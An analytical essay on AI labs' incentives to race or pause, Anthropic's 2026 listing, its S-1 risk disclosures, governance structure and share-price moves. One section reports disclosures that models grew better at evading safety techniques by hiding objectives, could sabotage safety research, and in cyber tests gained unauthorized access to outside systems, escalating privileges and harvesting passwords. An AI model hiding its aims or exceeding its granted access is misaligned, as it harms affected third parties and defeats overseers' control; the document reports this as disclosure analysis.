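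Suppose two labs share a market worth 200. If both race, they split it equally, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves them both with nothing. If both slow down, the chance is 5%. If only one slows down, it keeps just 40 of the market and its rival gets 160, with a 15% chance of disaster. On average, they can expect the following, with lab A's payoff first:

| | B races | B slows down |
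|---|---|---|
| A races | 80, 80 | 136, 34 |
| A slows down | 34, 136 | 95, 95 |

Each lab gains 15 if both slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses 46. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with 80 instead of 95. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays a similar argument from Anthropic, that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

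US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could include an agreement between AI labs to slow down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust investigations could discourage labs from cooperating on safety even when everyone would benefit. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent it. Labs may therefore be unable to legally arrange a coordinated slowdown without the government, even if it would cost them less than slowing down alone.

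A lab could also pause alone for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a lab stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if other labs do not follow. He thought critics had mostly attacked a version in which the lab never resumes.

In the example, suppose A pauses, then starts again once it is clear that B will not join in. A's share of the market falls from 100 to 90, and the risk is still 20% because the pause did not last. A then gets 72 and B gets 88. A loses 8 from the failed attempt instead of 46, and B would have done better by joining the pause, which would have given it 95.

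The change makes a pause worth trying even when B is much less likely to follow. If B will keep racing unless A goes first, an open-ended pause is worthwhile for A only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that B will follow. For the temporary pause, a 35% chance is enough. Irving admits that companies may be hard to persuade, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were really pausing.

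Investors can shift these odds. If they make it harder for a lab to raise money after a failed pause, and this costs the lab 10, the chance of B following has to be at least 55% for the pause to be worthwhile. If they reward the lab by 10 for pausing, it gains even if nobody follows. How a lab's own shares react when it delays alone therefore matters more than the fall in Nvidia's shares after a call for everyone to slow down.

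### Anthropic postpones a model

Anthropic announced such a delay on Monday 30 November, eleven days after its listing. It would begin the main training of its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along. Unlike Irving's proposal, the delay did not depend on what other labs did. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as first steps toward the laws he wanted for the whole industry. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

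Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the open and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, which added about $190 billion to its market value (정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%. If the new stock normally moves one-for-one with the market, its abnormal return was about +14%.

It would be wrong to credit all of this to the delay:

- The shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 on 24 November, as reported by Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, so bargain hunters may have been buying.
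- The rebound began before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes a gain of 10.98% on the previous Friday.
- The news about quantum-resistant encryption and the purchases by index funds, which complicate the whole week's rise, may also have lifted the shares that day.

Anthropic's stock gained 34% in the week to 2 December, according to Moadel (2026) in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, and about half of that gain came on the day of the announcement. The stock moved 9%, 11% and 16% on different days that week, so its daily returns were very noisy. If they normally had a standard deviation of 8%, the t-value for 30 November is about 1.8.

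The encryption news seems to have mattered, judging by other companies' shares. Cloudflare gained 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1% and CrowdStrike 8.3%, presumably because investors expected customers to spend more on protection. Investors had sold security shares over Mythos in April, and they seem to have learned from the rebound. Alphabet rose 7.4%, a gain of at least $222 billion if the company was worth $3 trillion or more, and its stake in Anthropic explains only about $25 billion of that. If investors had expected Google to benefit from a competitor's delay, Anthropic's shares should have fallen.

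The delay probably cost Anthropic too little for investors to punish it. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the company would lose only a little over 1% of its value. A larger fall would make sense only if investors thought rivals would use the six weeks to win customers permanently. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models, and it had just raised more than $100 billion, so it did not have to worry about how a lower share price would affect its next funding round.

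정 attributed the rise partly to investors' approval of the safety measures. The price change is not enough to confirm that, but it makes it unlikely that investors severely penalized the delay. If the delay had cost Anthropic 10% of its value, the other news would have had to add nearly 29% in one day to produce the rise.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. In BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Reuters took the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to release models quickly. The payoff example offers an explanation that does not involve investors. A lab could lose customers by adopting a long wait alone, even if it would gain from one that every lab had to observe. It would therefore choose a short wait for itself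 while asking for a longer one for everybody.

Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the 14-day wait over time. If it did so only after its rivals had adopted the same rule, competition would explain the decision better than investor pressure. If Anthropic shortened or dropped the wait after its share price fell, and its rivals hadn't changed their behavior, that would suggest investor pressure.

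## Anthropic's share listing and what it told investors about safety

Anthropic told investors in its S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, that safety concerns might lead it to delay or withhold a model. Five weeks later, it postponed its next one. Anthropic (2026) had announced a confidential first draft of the S-1 on 1 June, so the company and the regulator had almost five months to settle the wording.

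### Why a listing document is different evidence

Labs usually discuss danger in essays and interviews, where mistakes have few consequences for them. But if a listing document contains an important false statement, or leaves out a fact that makes it misleading, anyone who buys shares in the offering can sue. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can claim what they lost compared with the offer price. Anthropic offered about 980 million shares at $83 each, so a fall to $50 could have exposed it to claims of up to $32 billion.

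The website The State of AI argued that Anthropic's warnings about extinction had for years helped the company commercially by setting it apart as the lab that cared about safety. Once they appeared in a prospectus, the website said, the same warnings became a legal statement about what management thought could go wrong.

But the law mostly punishes omissions. Investors rarely sue a company for warning too much, so lawyers list every danger they can think of, and a danger's inclusion is weak evidence that managers expect it. Statements about past events are better evidence. In 2023 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse people's data when, the shareholders alleged, Facebook knew this had already happened. After that ruling, a company that knows of an embarrassing incident has a strong reason to report it as a fact.

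### What Anthropic disclosed

The risk factors section of Anthropic's filing, which lists what could harm investors, is 69,800 words long (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Facebook, now Meta, used 15,600 words when it went public in 2012. Much of the difference probably comes from how lawyers now write these documents, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with no comparable danger to describe, used 50,400 words.

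In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how lawyers would phrase the possibility of ending civilization. The filing attributes the fear to people inside and outside Anthropic who, in the key sentence quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

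In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Other passages are more specific. Anthropic told investors that:

- its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures
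- its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result"
- the models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could sabotage that work or the training of later models
- people have already circumvented its safeguards and may do so again
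- its most capable models could give meaningful help to someone trying to build chemical or biological weapons

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight. The account of these incidents is some of the strongest evidence in the filing, because victims or former employees could contradict it.

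### How other companies describe the danger

Listed companies had warned investors about AI for years, but in much milder terms. In its annual report for 2018, Microsoft warned that AI algorithms may be flawed and that their training data may be biased. Alphabet's report for the same year mentioned ethical, technological and legal problems that could hurt its brands. SpaceX, which also owns a frontier lab, listed its shares in June 2026, four months before Anthropic's filing. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to give such extreme, existential warnings, SpaceX's warnings must have been milder.

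Anthropic may believe that its technology is more dangerous than its rivals believe theirs is. But it also had less choice about disclosing the danger, because its chief executive had published long essays about catastrophe. If the prospectus had left the subject out, any shareholder who later lost money could have quoted those essays in court. A lab whose leaders have said little in public can more easily leave the danger out of its filings. The law therefore does more to keep labs' filings consistent with what they have already said than to bring out what they privately know. It could even encourage executives who plan to list their company to say less beforehand.

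The law also covers only harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026) criticized this in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and called for a second kind of prospectus about the risks to everyone else. The harm to others could be far larger than the harm to investors. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so if an accident did $10 trillion of damage and destroyed a company worth $1.5 trillion, other people would bear most of the loss. Share prices would therefore reflect too little of the danger even if investors were perfectly informed.

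Anthropic also listed its own principles as a risk. It had refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead other customers to delay purchases. Courts have so far disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

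This refusal is one of the few clear cases of a lab giving up a customer on ethical grounds. Anthropic's private valuation kept rising that spring, but its revenue rose faster, so investors could have disliked the refusal and still paid more for the company.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation permits a delay but does not require one. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests, but shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock can. Those shareholders would rarely win, because the law protects directors who have informed themselves, have no personal interest in the decision and act within the bounds of reason.

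Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form lets directors consider the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders. The trust, which elects most of the board, was meant to fix this. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would gain its power over the board gradually.

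Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
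| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Even if every Class A shareholder voted for faster releases, the founders' single Class F share would outvote them. They could not replace the board either, because the trust chooses most of its members and the founders can outvote Class A shareholders on the remaining seats. The structure therefore strongly protects a decision to delay a release from a shareholder vote, provided the founders and the trust support the delay.

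### Who can make the company miss its revenue target

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagined a launch for which the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved computing power. The safety team wants more time, but the finance chief knows that a delay would reduce the quarter's revenue. Sharma asked who could insist on the delay, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

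According to Anthropic's documents, a specialist team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. The assessment needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

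That exception matters in a race because a lab tempted to release a risky model will often argue that its rivals have already released something similar. Anthropic cannot rely on that argument without the approval of people who have no financial stake in the company. But the rule does not stop the chief executive from releasing a model that he sincerely but wrongly believes is safe.

The board could overrule or dismiss him, and the trust could appoint directors willing to do so. Mowshowitz doubted that this would work in a serious dispute. By his reading of the S-1, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will have real control only once enough founders have left.

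OpenAI's history suggests why employees matter. After its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They may have acted out of loyalty, but they also had a lot of money at stake, because a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion would have let them turn some of their shares into cash.

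If Mowshowitz is right about the employees' votes, the share price could still influence who controls Anthropic. Employees' Class E shares pay nothing, but many employees also own ordinary shares whose value depends on the next model. If the trust imposes a delay, outside shareholders cannot vote it down, but employees, who might lose a large part of their savings, could help the founders overturn it.

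Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Some of its appointments support this view. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January 2026 according to Anthropic (2026), is a former justice of California's supreme court. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Neither is known for work on AI alignment. But a former central banker is used to making decisions that investors dislike, and that experience might be as useful as technical knowledge if the trust ever had to defend a costly delay.

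Outsiders would find it very difficult to hold the trust to its rules. Sharma explained that a shareholder or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. If about 70% of Anthropic's shares carry votes, a 10% block would have cost around $110 billion in early December. Amazon and Google own more than that, but their shares are non-voting and so presumably do not count. The threshold prevents impatient investors from suing, but also shareholders who think Anthropic is neglecting safety. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement.

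### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

Sharma suggested that companies budget for a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic could easily afford one. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin was 11%, so its costs were about $15 billion. Even if a 90-day delay stopped all sales and saved no costs, it would use up only about 11% of the company's cash. A real delay would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

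Losing customers for years would be more serious because Anthropic has committed to so much spending. Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion in October. By the time of the listing, the prospectus showed $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The two figures may not count the same contracts. The larger one equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, about the same multiple as OpenAI's commitments in July.

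Some of these contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others and endanger its access to computing power. The trust and the founders' votes do not protect against this, because suppliers can demand payment without a shareholder vote. The contracts may therefore push Anthropic to keep up with its rivals more effectively than its shareholders could.

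Anthropic also told investors that its business depends on speed in using its models to help build better ones. Mowshowitz identified this, "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan. By his account, the company said it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The 14-day wait that Anthropic later adopted applies to this use of a new model, which might help explain why the wait is so short.

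### What it said about slowing down alone

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own, because the rest of Amodei's September plan had to apply to the whole industry. But on 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, whatever its rivals did.

The two positions are consistent if Anthropic regards six weeks as a scheduling decision and a real slowdown as something much longer. Alternatively, Mowshowitz may have been right that the company had played down what it would give up for safety. Labs usually have a motive to hide danger, but a company preparing to sell shares also has an obvious reason to hide how cautious it is.

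The S-1 probably made the delay easier. Anthropic had warned in it that it might delay or withhold models, so shareholders would have struggled to argue that it had misled them. They might have had a better case if the company had already decided on this postponement, without disclosing it, when it sold the shares eleven days earlier. But the shares rose well above the offer price after the announcement, so buyers in the offering had no loss to claim.

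### The offering and the first two weeks

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The offering broke the record that SpaceX had set in June, and the price then moved a great deal:

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) | – |
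| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November | about $88 | −9.1% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | – |

Intraday prices varied even more. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first morning, which briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reported a low of $75.61 on 24 November. At that point Anthropic was worth just under $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026).

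These valuations are not all comparable. The $1.5 trillion at the offer price and the $2 trillion at the opening include shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and to holders of its convertible notes. Faisal's figure apparently leaves those out, as does the $1.58 trillion for 3 December in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Comparing the $1.5 trillion with the $1.58 trillion would therefore suggest that Anthropic had gained 5% since its listing, when its share price had gained 46%.

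The share price jumped on the first day, and the sellers would have received almost $14 billion more if they had sold 980 million shares at the closing price of $97.17. Five days later, by the same reasoning, the sale price looked too high. How cheaply a lab can raise capital therefore depends heavily on the week in which it lists. Anthropic's models did not change enough that week to explain such a range of prices.

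### The autumn selloff

Anthropic went public during a steep fall in AI shares. Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500 lost 11.6%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5% (Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, Nvidia dropped 14% even though it had just reported strong results (Detrow (2026), *Tech stocks end the week on a down note, despite Anthropic's mega-IPO*).

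Reporters mostly blamed the sell-off on money and politics. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, wrote that investors doubted whether AI companies' high share prices and heavy spending were justified. The midterm elections had added to the worry, because candidates who wanted to slow data center construction had done well. Investors were also concerned about borrowing. In early November, Fortune treated S&P's negative credit outlook on Meta as a sign of the risks in the spending boom.

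None of these reports blamed a new model. In percentage terms, Nvidia's six-week loss was almost three times its one-day loss after DeepSeek released R1. A decline that lasts for weeks has no single event date, so an event study cannot test the reporters' explanations. But if those explanations are right, the largest recent losses for AI investors came from doubts about whether the industry could pay for its expansion. As with Alphabet in July, a manager who followed the share price would have had more reason to cut spending than to release a model early.

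The selloff also makes Anthropic's own share price hard to interpret. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%. Anthropic's abnormal return that day was −3.8% if its shares move one-for-one with the market, but +1.5% if they are twice as sensitive. Two days of trading were too few to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

The fall below the offer price on 24 November had no clear cause either. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) described another broad fall in technology shares. According to Faisal, Anthropic had also missed a rally in AI stocks the day before, which suggests that investors had some doubts about the company itself. In *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, Dina (2026) quoted an analyst who called the drop "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were only now working out what the shares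 were worth.

### What being listed changes

Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, and these may regularly disappoint investors. They had high expectations even before the listing. Third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, yet Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on the news. He thought the fall was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period, when customers disliked several of them and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, investors were judging the models partly by their sales.

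Anthropic's first results as a listed company will cover the three months to December. They will show little effect from the model's postponement, because Anthropic could not have sold it that soon anyway. Any lost revenue would appear later in 2027, if customers left for a rival in the meantime. That would be the first real case of Sharma's missed quarter. The delay on 30 November was a much easier test because it cost no immediate revenue and had the chief executive's support.

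Listing also changes what Anthropic may tell people privately. US rules forbid listed companies to give important information to selected investors unless they also publish it. Anthropic can therefore no longer win over an investor by sharing secret research, as Safe Superintelligence could with Nvidia, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential. Employees who know about an impressive model or an alarming test result may not trade on that knowledge before it becomes public.

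Listed companies have no general duty to report such a test result. They must disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and they must not make misleading statements. A dangerous ability found in a laboratory test is not a cyberattack on the company, and it may not matter to its profits. Disclosure law would therefore have required Anthropic to reveal a large theft of its customers' data, but perhaps not a finding like the one that led it to withhold Mythos.

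The listing gives researchers a daily share price for a company that does little except develop and sell AI models, but for now the price is too noisy to be much use. With daily noise of 8%, an announcement would have to move the shares by about 16% to stand out. If the noise settles at 3%, a 6% move would be enough, though that is still around $95 billion of market value.

Index fund trading will also make the share price harder to interpret this month, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. The shares reached a record $124.17 in early trading on 4 December, the day after Nasdaq announced this, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨*.

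The share price probably matters most to Anthropic's staff. The company seems to have worried about its effect on them before listing. Fortune reported in early November that Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. The question might screen out people who come mainly for the money, although candidates can easily guess the right answer.

Up to 303 million more shares and other securities could become available for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). At the 3 December share price, they would be worth almost $37 billion. A cluster of impressive announcements just before 15 December would fit the pattern that Edmans and colleagues found among chief executives, but one date would not be enough to establish that pattern. Researchers would need to compare announcements before many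 such dates with those in ordinary weeks, and check whether safety reports became rarer or later as the dates approached.
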